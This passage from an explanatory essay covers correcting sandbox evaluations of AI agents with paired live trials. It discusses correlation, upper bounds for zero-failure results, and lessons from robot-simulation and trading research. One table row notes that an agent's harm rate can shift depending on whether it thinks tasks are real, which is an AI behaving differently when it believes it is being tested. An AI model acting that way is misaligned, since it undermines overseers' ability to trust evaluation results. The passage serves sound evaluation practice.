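The 16 points already include every difference in the live runs, such as real customers, slow payments and a stricter judge. If maintainers had judged the live results of a coding agent, subtracting METR's 24 points as well would count their strictness twice. But 50 live tasks are too few to fill a manager's queue, so the estimate doesn't cover the effects of scale.

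### When simulation adds precision

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of correction to test robot arms. Its method, SureSim, combines many simulated trials with a few paired ones. SureSim calculates the margin of error more cautiously than the example above, so the margin stays valid with few trials.

Simulation makes the estimate more precise only if the differences between live and simulated results vary less than the live results themselves. In the example, the differences had a variance of 0.214 and the live results had a variance of 0.248, so the sandbox barely helped. If simulated and live scores have the same variance, this requires a correlation above 0.5, and in the example it was 0.53.

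The robot experiments used 60 paired trials at a time and show how much depends on the correlation:

| What the robot did | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Picked up many objects after training on a tomato | 0.72 | More than 25% |
| Put objects in a box from four starting positions | 0.59 | More than 20% |
| Did the same from only three of those positions | −0.05 | None |

The last row leaves out the hardest starting position. The simulator correctly showed that this position was harder than the others, but it didn't predict which objects would cause trouble in the easier positions. Similarly, a refund sandbox might correctly show that disputed refunds are harder than routine ones, but not which routine refunds will cause trouble. It would then be no help once the shop limits the agent to routine refunds.

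A shop can raise the correlation by reducing the effect of luck on each sandbox result. Badithela and colleagues averaged the results from 20 slightly different simulated starts for every real one. The shop could run each paired task ten times in the sandbox and use the average.

Another option is to give the sandbox less weight. In the worked case, giving it a little over half its full weight would reduce the margin to about 12 points. But Badithela and colleagues warn that an existing method of this kind can give ranges that contain the true value less often than they should.

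All these calculations assume that the paired tasks and the other sandbox tasks are random samples of the same work. The robot team couldn't fully meet this condition, because its extra simulated objects came from public collections and only approximated the 120 or so real ones. If, to be safe, the shop chose 50 easy requests for its live trial, the correction would be based on easy requests and could be badly wrong for the rest.

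### Why a multiplier can't correct a zero

If the agent made no dangerous payments in 1,000 sandbox tasks, doubling that rate still gives zero, as does multiplying it by 21, the size of OpenAI's worst miss. But a zero in testing doesn't rule out failures in live use. OpenAI's older tests found a 0.0% rate of extremist content in four models in a row, while the live rate ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies.

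A paired trial doesn't solve this problem either. If the agent never fails in the sandbox, the difference between the live and sandbox results is the live result, so the sandbox adds no information.

The shop should instead use the 3/n upper bound, which is 0.3% for 1,000 tasks without a failure. But if a failure can happen only with a real bank or a determined fraudster, only the 50 live runs count. Even if none of those runs fail, the upper bound is 6%, or 600 failures in a month with 10,000 requests.

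### Which correction fits which claim

A sandbox report usually makes several claims at once, and each needs its own correction:

| Claim | Likely error in the sandbox | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| "Our best version gets 79% right" | Too high, because the winner was probably lucky | Retest that version on fresh tasks |
| "It will get 70% right live" | Often too high, but sometimes too low on hard tasks | Add the average difference from a paired trial |
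| "It beats the other version" | Can go either way, especially if the lead is small | Run both versions on the same live tasks |
| "It will save $2 per request" | Usually too high, because the sandbox leaves out costs | Subtract checking, repairs and damage, and count unfinished work |
| "It will do as well at ten times the volume" | Too high if the work uses something scarce | Test at several scales |
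| "It causes harm in 2% of cases" | Can go either way, depending on the mix of tasks and whether the agent thinks they are real | Reweight the tasks to match live use, and vary realism and permission |
| "It never does anything dangerous" | Too low | Replace zero with an upper bound, and limit the damage |

The shop should retest the winner before the paired trial, because the difference measured in that trial won't correct for luck in the winner's original score. It should calculate savings after correcting the success rate, since a small drop in accuracy can remove most of the profit.

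### Where agents differ from trading strategies

The discount for a trading strategy is hard to estimate because a profitable idea earns less once other investors use it. But an agent that copies figures from invoices does no worse when a rival company uses the same agent, so a discount measured for that kind of task should remain valid until the model, the invoices or the rules change. A refund agent is more like a trading strategy, because fraudsters can share whatever works against it.

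Trading results are also much noisier than agents' results. By Harvey and Liu's test, it takes about 16 years of results to rule out luck for a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, while a busy shop can measure its agent's success rate within a month.

Traders can't easily get fresh data, so Harvey and Liu adjust for the number of attempts instead of relying on a retest. A shop gets new requests every day and can usually retest the winner.

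Finally, people can check many agent tasks one by one. The shop can look up whether a refund went to the right card, whereas a single profitable trade is almost no evidence of skill.

Checking is harder for other kinds of work. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo et al., 2026) reviews research on agents that write programs for robots and finds that researchers rarely measure whether a program that passes in a simulator also works on a real robot. In one test it cites, the best of 13 automatic judges of robot tasks had a balanced accuracy of 77%, where guessing would give 50%. In another analysis it cites, about a quarter of the failed runs involved a condition for success that was missing from the instructions or contradicted them. A paired trial can hide such errors if it uses the same faulty judge on both sides, so people should check a sample of the live results.

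The task therefore determines how much of the finance evidence applies. When the agent copies invoices, the shop still needs to allow for the cost of checking and for the possibility that the best version owes some of its score to luck, but it can mostly ignore crowding and adverse selection. When the agent handles refunds, the shop needs nearly all of the corrections, because customers can profit from the agent's mistakes and every large payment takes up the same manager's time.
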